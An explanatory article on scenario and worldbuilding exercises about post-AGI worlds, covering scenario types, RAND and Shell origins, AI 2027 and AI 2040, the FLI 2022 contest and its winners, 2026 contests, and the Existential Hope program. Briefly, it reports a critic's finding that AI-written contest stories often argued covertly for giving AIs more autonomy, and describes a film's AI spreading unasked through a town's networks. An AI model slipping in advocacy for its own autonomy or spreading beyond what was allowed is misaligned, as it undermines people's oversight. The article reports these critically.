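# Scenario and worldbuilding exercises depicting post-AGI worlds

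## What is a post-AGI worldbuilding exercise?

A post-AGI worldbuilding exercise is an organised attempt to describe, in concrete detail, a society in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. AGI is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. A post-AGI world is one where either has arrived and begun to change how people live. Contest entrants, forecasters, civil servants, social scientists and wargame players have produced such descriptions, which range from a thousand-word story to a year-by-year chronicle with its own economic model.

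*On the Geopolitics of AGI* (Mitre and Predd) doesn't separate AGI from superintelligence, using "AGI" for human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that the definition mattered when the American research organisation RAND asked participants to play through the arrival of AGI. Their advice to the government depended on how much time they thought it had, which depended in turn on what they took AGI to be. Similarly, an author who puts ten years between AGI and superintelligence has ten years of fairly recognisable human society to describe, compared with almost none if the gap is three months.

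The word "worldbuilding" comes from fiction. In 2022, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, launched a contest for post-AGI worlds and defined worldbuilding as constructing a coherent and fairly detailed fictitious world, as novelists and scriptwriters do to prepare a setting for a plot.

### One idea in several forms

Suppose that in 2040 most people live on a public dividend, a regular payment from the state to every resident. A similar payment appears in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until that year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), this "citizen's dividend" starts in 2033 at $25,000 per person a year and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for steep falls in prices. The versions below are invented.

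A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability and a date, that someone can later score. "There is a 15% chance that in 2040 more than half of American adults will get most of their income from a federal dividend" is a forecast. In 2041 anyone with the income statistics can check whether it happened. A single result would not show whether 15% was a good estimate, so forecasters score themselves over many claims.

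A scenario is a connected account of one way events could unfold, though not necessarily the way its author thinks most likely. An exploratory scenario might read: "Between 2030 and 2034, AI takes over most office work. Tax revenue from AI companies rises sharply, and Congress, facing an election, uses part of it to fund a monthly payment. Countries without their own AI companies cannot afford to copy the scheme, and by 2040 many of their citizens are applying for American residency." Its author would normally present it alongside others, such as one in which wages don't fall and one in which the owners of AI keep the gains.

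A normative scenario describes a future that its author recommends. A normative version of the dividend scenario still includes the payment but focuses on what makes it work: "The payment lasts because every resident owns shares in the AI companies, so no later government can quietly let it shrink." Backcasting builds such a scenario by starting with the outcome and working backward through the steps it requires. If everyone is to receive the dividend in 2040, the shares must exist by 2036, which requires the legislature to pass a law by 2034 and a party to campaign on it in 2032.

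A short story might begin, "Marta's dividend arrived on the first of the month, and by the third her son had asked for half of it." The writer doesn't have to estimate how likely this world is or judge whether dividends are a good thing. The story can show the family quarrel, which a forecast would leave out. Worldbuilding is the work behind the story: deciding who pays the dividend, who is ineligible and what happens to rents, so that a second story set in the same world would not contradict the first.

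### Predictive, exploratory and normative scenarios

Published usage is looser than these definitions. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) report that scholars themselves admit to considerable confusion over what "scenario" means. Some use the word to mean a path of events, and others a picture of an end state.

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson, Höjer and colleagues, 2006) classifies scenarios by what the user wants to know. Predictive scenarios address what will happen, exploratory scenarios address what can happen, and normative scenarios address how to reach a chosen target. Each category has two subtypes, which are listed in the practitioners' guide *Scenario methods*.

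| Category | Subtype | The question, for the dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Forecast | On the likeliest course of events, what share of income will come from public payments in 2040? |
| Predictive | What-if | What will that share be if AI takes over most office work by 2033? |
| Exploratory | External | What might companies, voters and foreign states do that would bring a dividend about or block it? |
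| Exploratory | Strategic | What could follow if a government brought in a dividend early? |
| Normative | Preserving | How could existing pension and benefit systems stretch to a living income for all? |
| Normative | Transforming | What new taxes or forms of ownership would a dividend need if those systems cannot pay for it? |

The predictive row is disputed. Börjeson and colleagues acknowledge that early scenario developers such as Herman Kahn would not have called a prediction a scenario, but they include predictions because so many practitioners use the word that way. The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027*, belongs in this row. In it, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) gave a month-by-month account of superhuman AI, stated that it was not a recommendation, and described their goal as "predictive accuracy". The story still differs from their forecast. When they published it, they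 thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) is a clear example of the exploratory kind. It describes five plausible futures, with no prediction of which will happen. The Future of Life Institute contest was more normative. Its organisers told entrants that worldbuilding in this context was "not prediction" and asked for worlds that were both plausible and aspirational.

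One study can also mix categories. *AI 2040* describes itself as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but presents the effects of governments adopting its plan as predictions. Astral Codex Ten explains that the American government in the story is assumed to be wise, while other countries behave as the authors really expect, which includes trying to thwart America when it suits them. The study would therefore be wrong if an American president proposed the deal with China and China flatly refused, but not if no president ever proposed it.

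### From RAND and Shell to AI

Kahn, a defence analyst at RAND, began telling brief stories in the late 1940s about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, according to strategy+business. By the 1950s this had become a planning method. According to Millett's *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (2009), Kahn set out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union and so convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes. He defined scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that focus attention on causes and decision points. Aligica's *Uncertainty, Human Action, and Scenarios* reproduces Kahn's list of their uses, one of which is to serve as artificial case histories where real cases are scarce. This use fits AGI particularly well because no one has lived in a post-AGI society, just as no one had fought a nuclear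 war between superpowers when Kahn was writing.

The method reached business through the Hudson Institute, which Kahn founded after RAND, and through Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Wack's first trial, around 1970, combined two uncertainties about France, how much natural gas would be available and whether the country would liberalise its oil market, to produce four scenarios. Neither these nor the next set, which his team made for Shell as a whole, were of much use. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalls that the second set covered a wide span of futures and that each scenario was internally consistent, but that top management could draw no strategy or action from it. His team then studied the main actors one at a time, which produced findings managers could use. For instance, Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink under every scenario, so Iran would have reason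 to stop expanding production and seek higher prices. By Wack's account, Shell was prepared for the 1973 oil crisis, though not for its timing.

That account is the founding legend of the field, and it comes from the man who ran the project. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on the scenario archives, gives a less enthusiastic account. In it, Shell's planners passed the first scenarios to policymakers in Britain and the United States to alert them to the threat from OPEC, the cartel of oil-producing states, and came to see scenarios as a way to give the company an "inner image of future success". This is broadly consistent with the view in Harvard Business Review (2013) that Shell's scenario planning was never really about prediction. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, judge that Shell's later scenarios, which senior leaders took more ownership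 of, had far deeper impact than the early ones, although they were perhaps less farsighted.

Wack also moved away from Kahn's scenarios, which had described paths into the future. He and Ian Wilson at General Electric described alternative end states and cared less about the steps that led to them. Wilson's team at first assigned rough probabilities to its futures. Wack refused to do so because he wanted Shell to stop relying on forecasts, and probabilities made scenarios look like forecasts. Wilson later agreed with him.

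Writers of AI scenarios have taken up both habits. *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, is a path in Kahn's sense, and so are the two longer works he and his colleagues wrote afterwards. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the five futures from 2025, lists *What 2026 Looks Like* among its models, alongside recent work by RAND and Shell. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, an essay from the research group Convergence Analysis, gives the usual argument for borrowing these methods, which is that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods can reliably predict AI, so strategists should check their plans against several plausible futures.

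### What the exercises are for

People run these exercises to predict, test a policy, find out what people want, persuade, and give a group a shared aim. These purposes have conflicting requirements for a text, so the same work can serve one well and another badly.

*AI 2027* is concrete so that readers can see, years later, who was right. But every added detail is another chance to be wrong. If a story contains ten independent details and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten come true is about 11%. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said on the podcast AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team tried to choose the likeliest option on the large questions, such as timing and government involvement, and then filled in particulars that it knew to be improbable. He recalled that the specific goals it gave its AIs had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. A reader who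 wants a forecast therefore has to separate the main predictions from the incidental details, and the prose gives little help because a story doesn't state how likely each event is. The team's own example, in the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, is that nobody writes a story in which the government nationalises AGI "with 38% probability".

The same essay argues for using scenarios to test policies. A writer takes a proposal and tries to write a believable story in which it succeeds, repeatedly asking what each government or company would do next. While drafting their own plan, the essay's authors had the United States and China agree to pause AI development, then noticed that neither could check on the other because much of the verification technology did not exist. They added a crash programme to build it. The actors in such a story must behave believably, even if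 the story itself is unlikely. The essay acknowledges that a plausible story of success is only a minimum requirement, and that a policy that meets it may still be bad.

Leaving out likely events can make a scenario less accurate as a prediction but more useful for testing policies. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* deliberately omits new government interventions, even though governments will surely do something about AI before 2030. Policymakers can then add their own proposals to the scenarios and see what changes.

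An exercise meant to find out what people want needs a different kind of freedom in its assumptions. The Future of Life Institute reasoned that people must imagine possible futures before they can say which they would like, and its contest rules excluded major wars and catastrophes. It also hoped that the entries would suggest real policies, and a commenter on the announcement raised a good objection to this. If people had been asked in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID, they would have written about a virus that spreads slowly and masks that work better than real ones do, and a government that planned from those stories would have chosen the wrong lockdowns. Entrants who have to describe a happy 2045 will likewise assume that AI is easy to control. Answering a related complaint about realism, one of the organisers said they had kept much of the world familiar in order to vary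 one thing at a time, and did not claim the result was very likely. That is a fair defence of the contest as a survey of hopes, but a weaker defence of it as a source of policy, unless entrants follow the commenter's advice to start from realistic conditions and have only human actions, however difficult, bring about the good outcome.

How persuasive a scenario is depends on its audience. The team behind *AI 2027* had the blogger Scott Alexander rewrite its material in a more engaging style. For *AI 2040*, the team moved the question of who gets which galaxies out of the main text. Astral Codex Ten says it did so because it feared that policymakers in Washington would find the subject too weird. One reader in a discussion thread on *AI 2040* suspected that much of it was still too "out there" to persuade politicians. If so, the plan could meet all of the team's own criteria and still not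 persuade the people who would have to carry it out.

Building a common purpose is the aim that conflicts most with prediction. Teams can usually agree that a scenario is plausible but rarely on how probable it is. Millett reports that opponents of assigning probabilities argue that forcing the question damages the common purpose the exercise was supposed to create. Millett, who has worked on more than 100 scenario projects, worries instead about leaving probabilities out. Without them, teams and executives drift towards the futures they find most interesting, which tend to reflect their own organisation's habits and wishful thinking.

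## What do worldbuilding contests ask for and receive?

The Future of Life Institute's 2022 worldbuilding contest set rules for the world that entrants had to depict. The year is 2045, and AGI has existed for at least five years. AI is transforming the world "sector by sector". The United States, the European Union and China keep a steady if uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are becoming major players. No major war or global catastrophe has happened. The world is not dystopian, and its future looks bright.

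Within that setting, each team had to submit a timeline, two short stories, a set of written answers and a piece of art, music or video. The timeline ran from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one figure, such as a rise in GDP, for every year. Teams could skip years and be judged less favorably, but entries that covered fewer than ten years were disqualified. Each story followed one person through a day in 2045 in 750 to 1,000 words. The written answers responded to fourteen questions, most with a limit of 250 words. The first questions asked how the world had kept AGI safe and whether one AI system was far more powerful than the rest. Others asked how much wealth inequality had changed, how long the richest 1% and the poorest 20% lived, and which human rights the United States respected less than in 2022.

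The parts had to fit together, so an institution mentioned in an answer might reappear in a story. This is a reasonable way to make authors think a world through, since they could leave out daily life if they wrote only a timeline, or who governs if they wrote only a story. The media piece was less popular. Several commenters on the launch announcement said they could write but not draw or compose, and one suggested that the institute hire a single illustrator for all the worlds.

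According to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition* page, 144 teams entered, with 352 members from 44 countries. Twenty teams became finalists, and the institute invited the public to comment on their entries before ranking them.

The total prize money is unclear. The institute advertised "$100,000+" at launch and "up to $100,000" later, but the prizes it listed add up to $70,000 at most. It offered one first prize of $20,000, two second prizes of $10,000 each, five third prizes of $2,000 each and ten fourth prizes of $1,000 each. Judges could also give up to five discretionary awards of up to $2,000 each.

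### Three winning worlds

Mako won first prize for world number 281 (Jones, 2022, *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*). Jackson Wagner, a finalist, summarised that world in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*. A superintelligent AI designs a symbiotic organism that lives inside human bodies and improves people's health and intelligence. Humanity then builds hive-mind structures in orbit around the sun to conduct its "Long Reflection", a proposed period for settling what to value before doing anything irreversible.

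In the comments under that summary, the creator of world 281 corrected the claim that the organism, Brightmoss, comes from a flesh-eating fungus. People in that world tell this story at retreats where screens are banned, and it goes back to mistaken analyses that civilians made after someone first distributed Brightmoss illegally. Few forecasts describe both what is true in their world and what some of its inhabitants wrongly believe, and why.

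A team of seven Cambridge academics won one of the second prizes with "Core Central". *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes the entry under its other title, "Meraki". In this world, the largest supercomputer ever built lies underground in Marie Byrd Land, a part of Antarctica that no country claims. It hosts Core Central, an AI that directs continental and regional "Cores", which handle much of the administration of human society. The Cores are too alien for conversation, and most people rarely notice them. People deal instead with Avatars, cheerful and often embodied AIs that work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats. The Future of Life Institute's *Imagine A World*, a podcast series about eight of the entries, adds that this system eventually takes the world "beyond" nation states.

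In the team's account, Core Central is safe mainly because funding for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, rose enormously from the late 2020s. An AI system also founded a new United Nations agency that employs humans and Avatars to make sure Core Central takes account of many cultures' values. This is an odd safeguard unless the founding AI was already trustworthy, so Core Central's safety depends mostly on the alignment research of the 2020s. The world's official summary describes only the funding for that research.

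"Hall of Mirrors", which won a third prize, handles the same problem by keeping the AGI in strict quarantine. In its scenario, DeepMind has one AGI, Siren, which composes music and has written a few books on carefully chosen subjects. DeepMind screens everyone who hears the music and monitors them afterwards. Siren has almost no other effect on the world, and less capable AI does the rest of the work.

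Michael Vassar, who led the team, described the result in an episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Imagine*. In this world, AI could replace nearly all office workers but hasn't. In most organisations, people spend the day on office politics and then recover with an AI therapist. People live in separate media bubbles. The largest is Chinese and Confucian, and hundreds of millions of people are stuck in pornographic ones. Cryptocurrency has made wealth so hard to trace that kidnapping gangs keep the best records of who is rich, and startups buy those records to find investors. Even so, food and travel are cheap, medicine is better, and most people live calmly.

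In the interview, Vassar called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive even as fast as it does in the story and for people to handle it carefully enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival. He thought AGI would most likely take much longer. He also gave the story's social system a more than 70% chance of falling apart well before it reached the state he described.

The contrived parts of Vassar's scenario come from the contest's rules, which required AGI by 2040 and a world that was still doing well in 2045. Vassar believed that these two things hardly go together. In the parts he was free to choose, he said he tried to avoid developments with a probability below about 10%. His teammate Matija Franklin advised him on what readers would find too weird. Vassar dropped a plot about a stolen presidential election in 2032 because Franklin thought it too political,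 although Vassar considered it realistic.

### The contests of 2026

Later contests have mostly asked for a single piece of work rather than a dossier. The one that offers the most prize money is the Future Vision XPRIZE, a $3.5 million film competition founded by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. XPRIZE's *Lights, Camera, Moonshot* called for a three-minute film or trailer and a treatment (a written outline) of up to 12 pages. Entries had to show a "compelling, hopeful" future that technology makes possible, but they didn't have to include a timeline or AGI.

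The Future Vision XPRIZE received more than 2,500 entries, about seventeen times as many as the Future of Life Institute had received. The winner, announced in Los Angeles in September 2026, was *The Gifted*, a trailer that a filmmaker known as Jeff Synthesized made with AI. *AI-Made Sci-Fi Project The Gifted Wins $2.5M Future Vision XPRIZE* (Mega, 2026) reported that the main prize is a $2.5 million equity investment in a feature film rather than cash for the filmmaker, and that it comes with $100,000 for developing the screenplay. Four runners-up received $100,000 each.

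*The Gifted* is about an 11-year-old boy who tries to rebuild his dead mother from her texts, her voice and her diary. Summaries differ on what happens next. In Mega's, the AI starts to affect the world in unexpected ways. In Newsroom America's *Filmmaker Jeff Synthesized Wins Future Vision XPRIZE With 'The Gifted'* (2026), which restates an announcement by Google, one of the competition's partners, something emerges across the town's networks and quietly looks after everybody. An AI that spreads through a town's networks without anyone having asked for it could also be the start of a film about a dangerous AI. The 2022 questionnaire would have made the entrant explain who controlled it and how it stayed safe. A three-minute trailer can leave that out and show only the boy and his mother. *The Gifted* also won the public vote.

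The Protopian Prize is a short-story contest that ran from May to July 2026. Its hosts were Metagov, which calls itself a laboratory for digital self-governance, and the Public AI Network. "Protopian" comes from the writer Kevin Kelly, one of the judges, and means a future that improves gradually and is never perfect. The call for entries asked for stories about people who work towards a freer society, meet obstacles and bring about real change. It ruled out both collapse and "revolutionary leaps". There were two prizes, one for stories about public AI and one for stories about democratic futures. For the winners' showcase, the hosts promised readings that would consider the pathways from 2026 to each imagined future. The Future of Life Institute wanted the timelines in its contest to show such pathways too.

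GPU World's *What if the world had one GPU per person?* has the most precise premise. GPUs are the chips that run AI models, and only a few million of those made each year can run the best models efficiently. Entrants must imagine that AI stops getting smarter on 1 September 2026, so superintelligence never arrives, but that it keeps getting faster and cheaper. By 2040 there is the equivalent of 8 billion GPUs, enough for everyone on Earth to use a leading 2026 model all day. This isn't strictly a post-AGI world, but it is a useful comparison because any changes in these stories must come from wider access to AI, not from smarter AI. Entries could be fiction or nonfiction, of 1,000 to 5,000 words, and were due by 31 October. The prizes total $100,000, with $40,000 for first place. The organisers promised to name the winners in December 2026 and had not done so by the 5th.

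The Future of Life Institute has also returned to contests with Keep The Future Human, which has a different aim. The contest shares its name with an essay by Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's leaders, that argues against building AGI and superintelligence. Entrants may submit any kind of creative work, but they must include a plan for distributing it. They must publish the work in the 48 hours before the results, and publishing earlier disqualifies them. In 2022 the institute collected worlds and then looked for ways to publicise them. This time entrants have to arrange the publicity themselves, and the timing suggests that the organisers want many works to appear at once.

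### What the rules decide in advance

A contest's entries can't be evidence for something the contest stipulates. Even if AGI stayed under control in all 144 worlds from 2022, nobody would learn from them how hard AGI is to control, because a world in which control failed would have broken the rules.

| Contest | What the premise fixes | What the entries cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2022 | AGI by 2040, no major war or catastrophe, a bright 2045 | Whether people would control AGI and keep the peace |
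| Future Vision XPRIZE | A hopeful future built on technology | Whether technology improves the future |
| Protopian Prize | Steady, incremental progress | Whether change would be gradual |
| GPU World | No smarter AI after 1 September 2026, and access for everyone by 2040 | Whether AI progress would stop, or access would spread so evenly |

The Future of Life Institute explained its assumptions in a note added to the announcement in January 2022. It said it had assumed a good outcome so that entrants would have to work out exactly how the world might avoid wars, catastrophes and upsets of power when AGI arrives.

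The entries give different answers. The Cambridge team relied on research funding and a UN agency, and Vassar's team on quarantine. Wagner's own world, number 88, starts with better government. Countries adopt prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as probability estimates, and liquid democracy, in which people can vote themselves or lend their vote to someone they trust. These countries grow faster, so others copy them, and the resulting governments are competent enough to recognise the danger from AI and agree on a plan. The contest can't show which approach would be most likely to work, because an entry qualified only if its approach worked in the world it described.

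Wagner later admitted that his world made the spread of prediction markets look effortless, when in reality reform on that scale is unlikely to succeed and would take many people's hard work. He thought his hope of inspiring that work partly excused the lack of realism. Daniel Kokotajlo, the commenter who gave the example of COVID, had warned of this risk when the contest was announced.

The rule against dystopia worked less well. Wagner was surprised by how gloomy many of the entries were, with many featuring powerful corporations and climate crisis. They were mostly not gloomy about alignment, which he attributed to contestants not realising that it was a hard problem. Entrants who think alignment is easy and entrants who think it nearly hopeless therefore submitted the same result, so a reader can't tell from the worlds alone which view an entrant holds.

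Some critics argued that no plausible world could obey the rules. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, followed by a singularity, a burst of technological change so fast that familiar institutions would not survive it. On that view, a world in 2045 could not have both five-year-old AGI and a recognisable balance of power. Another commenter replied using a well-known account of slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles in eight years before it first doubles in two. Doubling in eight years means growth of about 9% a year. If growth reaches 9% halfway through those eight years, and the AI of that moment counts as AGI, four years of the slow doubling remain, followed by the two-year doubling. The singularity would then come at least six years after AGI, so there could be five years of AGI in a world that still makes sense.

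The arithmetic shows that the premise is coherent given one view of AI progress and a fairly modest definition of AGI, but not that the view is right. One of the organisers was content with that, and described the target as a scenario that was interesting but "not too interesting". Kokotajlo suggested a different way round the rule. The AGI might already have every advanced technology but release it slowly because humans have asked it to, and the great powers might keep their importance only because the AGI hands decisions back to them. This world would satisfy every rule but be nothing like the one the rules seem to describe. An ambitious entrant could do a lot with this, but it also means that two entries can formally share a premise and have very little in common.

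### Who pays, and for what

Organisers' interests are easiest to see in the XPRIZE. In *Peter Diamandis offers $3.5 million to filmmakers* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Diamandis says that people who have only frightening images of the future have no reason to want to live there. He spoke during a run of layoffs that companies had linked to AI. Google, a partner in the competition, asked for "optimistic, technology-forward" films and recommended its own film-making tool, Flow, in the same announcement. According to XPRIZE (2026), Google will also supply AI tools for the winning feature, and the sponsors include the software company Salesforce and the investment firm ARK Invest. A Google vice president and Salesforce's chief brand officer were two of the five final judges.

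None of this shows that the sponsors picked the winner. The other three judges were an astrophysicist, a novelist and the son of the creator of *Star Trek*, and *The Gifted* also came first with the public. The sponsors influenced the contest earlier, through the call for entries, which gave no obvious way to enter to a filmmaker who expects AI to put most people out of work and leave them worse off. The 2,500 entries are therefore poor evidence of what filmmakers think AI will do.

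Non-profit organisers have interests too. The Future of Life Institute listed better messaging among the goals of its 2022 contest. It knew that warnings persuade people better when they come with something positive, and it had too little positive material. After the contest, it ran a scriptwriting competition with the organisation Hollywood, Health and Society and the Writers Guild of America East, for the pilot of a television series set in a future that most people would want to live in. One of the Protopian Prize's two awards is for stories about public AI, the cause that one of its hosts is named after. One of GPU World's three judges, Matt Huang, belongs to the investment firm Paradigm, which is a sponsor. The other sponsor, Guardian Angel Intelligence, has its page on the website of another judge, the writer Gwern Branwen. GPU World's organisers don't insist on optimism, though. They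 ask whether universal AI will lead to a "panopticon" of constant surveillance, and entrants may argue that it will.

### Entries written with AI

Contests differ on whether AI should write the entries. Diamandis said he did not want a script and a film made by AI "without a human in the loop". A trailer made with AI later won. This was consistent with his condition, because one person developed the project and drew on a personal story, but it shows that such a rule excludes little. Protocolized's *Jamverse Jam contest closes today* announced a 2026 contest for small pieces of worldbuilding set in a shared fictional universe. The contest encourages AI use and does not limit the number of entries.

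GPU World allows entrants to use language models but advises against it. Its organisers warn that the models tend to make writing less original and less good, and that these faults are especially obvious to anyone who reads many such texts together, as judges do.

A contest for AI-written fiction gives some support to this. In the Hacker News discussion *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, a commenter quoted Branwen, who found that a large fraction of the stories could be read as hidden allegories about chatbots, usually about how powerless AIs are and why people should give them more autonomy. Most of the judges hadn't noticed this while reading. This is one critic's interpretation, since whether a story seems allegorical depends partly on the reader. The reviewer's first impression in Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* was that the work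 was neither slop nor especially good, which the reviewer thought was also true of much human fiction.

AI assistance doesn't seem to stop a story from winning. *Award-Winning AI Literature* reports that Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award received 2,107 entries in its latest round. The organisers counted 491 of them, or 23%, as partly created with AI, yet three of the four winners in the general division had used it. Four winners are too few to prove much, and they used AI to very different extents. The grand prize winner apparently used it only to invent a disease's name. Another winner started from text that ChatGPT had produced, then corrected its pronouns and logic and changed the ending.

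For a literary prize, entrants' use of AI is mostly a question of fairness and taste. It matters more for a contest that hopes to learn which futures people want. If several hundred entrants ask the same few models for a hopeful 2045, the organisers will receive several hundred worlds but far fewer independent ideas. If Branwen is right, some of those worlds will also contain arguments for AI autonomy that the entrants didn't intend to make. GPU World asks entrants to disclose their use of AI, which would at least let readers compare entries made with AI to those made without it.

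## What is the existential hope program trying to achieve?

The Foresight Institute, a San Francisco non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, runs Existential Hope, a program that asks people to describe good futures in the belief that this makes those futures more likely. Like the contest organisers above, it gives prizes, but it also holds workshops, teaches worldbuilding and publishes its own scenarios. The most detailed of these, AI Pathways, follows two possible worlds to 2035, neither of which depends on AGI.

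### Where the term comes from

"Existential hope" began as the counterpart of existential risk. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, so that the term covers more than extinction. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. An "existential eucatastrophe" is the opposite, an event after which expected value is much higher than before, and existential hope is the chance of one. J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden turn for the better at the end of a fairy tale.

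Cotton-Barratt and Ord give the example of a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. Suppose, using invented numbers, a free future is worth 100 and permanent captivity 0. Before the takeover, the chance of a free future is 80%, so the expected value is 80. The takeover cuts the chance to 5% and the expected value to 5, which makes it an existential catastrophe. If people later overthrow the regime and the chance returns to 80%, the expected value rises back to 80, which makes the overthrow a eucatastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the Earth has probably already had at least one eucatastrophe, the origin of life.

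By this definition, a dull treaty that made a takeover impossible could be a eucatastrophe, because it would improve the odds for everything afterwards. Being pleasant doesn't make a society a eucatastrophe, since it might still collapse the next year. Cotton-Barratt and Ord associated existential hope with preparing the world well for whatever obstacles come. They didn't argue that picturing good futures would help.

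Allison Duettmann, president of the Foresight Institute, founded the website ExistentialHope.com. Moore (2018) quotes her call for a move from "fatalism in the face of doomsday" to "intelligent optimism", backed by tools that lead to action. At the time, the site offered public Google Docs with reading lists and suggested actions. The program now also has a podcast and, according to the institute's *Existential Hope* page, supports seven fellows a year.

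The program's early scenarios were brief. *Existential Hope Day 2023* (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023) collects six from a one-day workshop in San Francisco. In "Flying Cows", electric bikes fly along routes above the countryside among drone birds. "Good Singularity" lists signs that the world is on course after ten years, including fewer wars and higher approval ratings for Congress, which anyone could check. But the scenario also relies on a "true truth system" that makes society transparent, without explaining who runs it or how it decides what is true.

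### The course, the gallery and the meme prize

The program's free online course takes about 90 minutes and tries to get more structured ideas from people. Existential Hope's *Worldbuilding AI Futures Course Worksheet* starts every learner in the same 2035, where AI is powerful but "still a tool". AI speeds up work in medicine, energy and materials, but automation has disrupted office work, public policy hasn't kept up, and many people are losing out. Learners choose a technology, list three to five values and design a way of governing that upholds at least two of them. The finished world must include a new or reformed institution and a major crisis that its people have overcome.

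In an assignment on backcasting, learners summarise their imagined 2035, then write what happened in 2030 and 2033 and what marked success in 2035. They also name an obstacle, an alternative path, something someone could do today and the part of the plan that is too idealistic. This is a loose form of backcasting because the dates run forwards after the opening summary. A learner can fill in 2030 and 2033 with two encouraging events without asking whether the second depended on the first.

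Learners can submit their worlds to a public gallery. In "The Dawn of the Living Council", open-source AI has replaced failed corporate technology networks. "The Open Horizon Network" also moves away from profit-driven digital monopolies, and "Promptopia 2035" uses mainly tool AI. As with the contests, the gallery can't show that people prefer AI to remain a tool, since the worksheet requires learners to assume it will.

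For 2026 the program offered $10,000 in prizes for Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course*, half of it for the best overall world. The criteria on the course page include coherence and whether a reader could trace a path from today to that world. A separate $10,000 meme prize, which closed on 1 November, was for a meme, a short thread or a video of under two minutes about a realistic, hopeful future. Its criteria included how likely people would be to share the entry.

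### Two paths to 2035

Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* (August 2025) describes in much more detail how a society would work. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, who directs the program, wrote its two scenarios after interviewing researchers, technologists and officials. Thirteen people contributed to each scenario. The economist Anton Korinek contributed to one, and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, contributed to the other. Cotton-Barratt was also a contributor.

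In the Tool AI pathway, developers build powerful systems but limit their agency (how far they pursue goals on their own) and often keep them narrow. The idea is that such systems could supply many of the benefits people expect from AGI while humans keep making the decisions. National and regional "capital dividend funds" own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories, and pay the dividends to citizens. *AI 2040* has a similar citizen's dividend, but in this pathway the money comes from tools.

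A commenter on the Foresight Institute's launch post liked the funds because owning capital could give people income and influence even without a wage. They noted that the scenario still includes poverty, and expected demand for physical work to lift most people out of it, at least until robots could do nearly all of those jobs. This future allows robot fleets and automated factories, so limiting an AI's independence doesn't protect anyone's job.

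The other pathway is d/acc, short for decentralised, democratic, defensive acceleration. It assumes that technology advances quickly, that people prioritise technology that protects them, and that many groups build it without central direction. Its institutions are mostly local. A neighbourhood microgrid of solar panels and batteries stays connected to the main grid and earns money by trading electricity and helping to keep the grid stable. In a blackout it disconnects at once and supplies the neighbourhood. Software predicts demand and shifts power between the grid, community batteries and electric vehicles. Container farms and seed cooperatives supplement large-scale agriculture and provide some food if supply chains fail. Scientists divide their careers among universities, prediction markets, open-source projects and business, so they depend less on any one employer.

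The pathway acknowledges a problem it calls "resilience inequality". Rich communities can afford several days of backup power, while poor ones remain exposed when the grid fails. The commenter agreed, and added that batteries are still far too expensive to store days of electricity, container farms are very inefficient if they use artificial light, and most scientists would rather specialise. The point about batteries is the most damaging, because the pathway depends on resilience paying for itself, and batteries make their money from short daily trades. If the extra days of storage never pay for themselves, only communities with money to spare will buy them, so the design itself would produce the inequality.

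The two pathways can be combined. For example, a community could run its microgrid with tool AI. But decentralisation makes the limits on tools harder to enforce because there are more developers to watch. Erkers discusses how to combine the pathways, and the trade-off between safety and speed, in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025).

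The Foresight Institute uses the scenarios to explore possible futures and to get readers to consider which are worth pursuing. In its announcement on the forum LessWrong, it called them "not predictions or endorsements", but on its website it presents them as "desirable, realistic futures" and asks readers which one they would most like to help bring about.

Foresight also worked with Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities for future events, to write forecasting questions about milestones in each pathway. This is a good way to keep a hopeful scenario tied to evidence. The questions stay open until 2030, five years before the scenarios end, so they mostly test the early steps. A $5,000 prize that ran until November 2025 rewarded the eight best commenters, judged on the quality of their insights rather than the accuracy of their forecasts. A low probability on a milestone would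 suggest that the conditions a pathway assumes are unlikely to hold, but it would not refute the pathway, which is only meant to be plausible under those conditions.

### Does picturing a good future make people act?

The reasoning behind all this work can be put as two premises and a conclusion:

1. People work towards futures they can picture.
2. Few people have described good futures.
3. Describing good futures will therefore lead to better outcomes.

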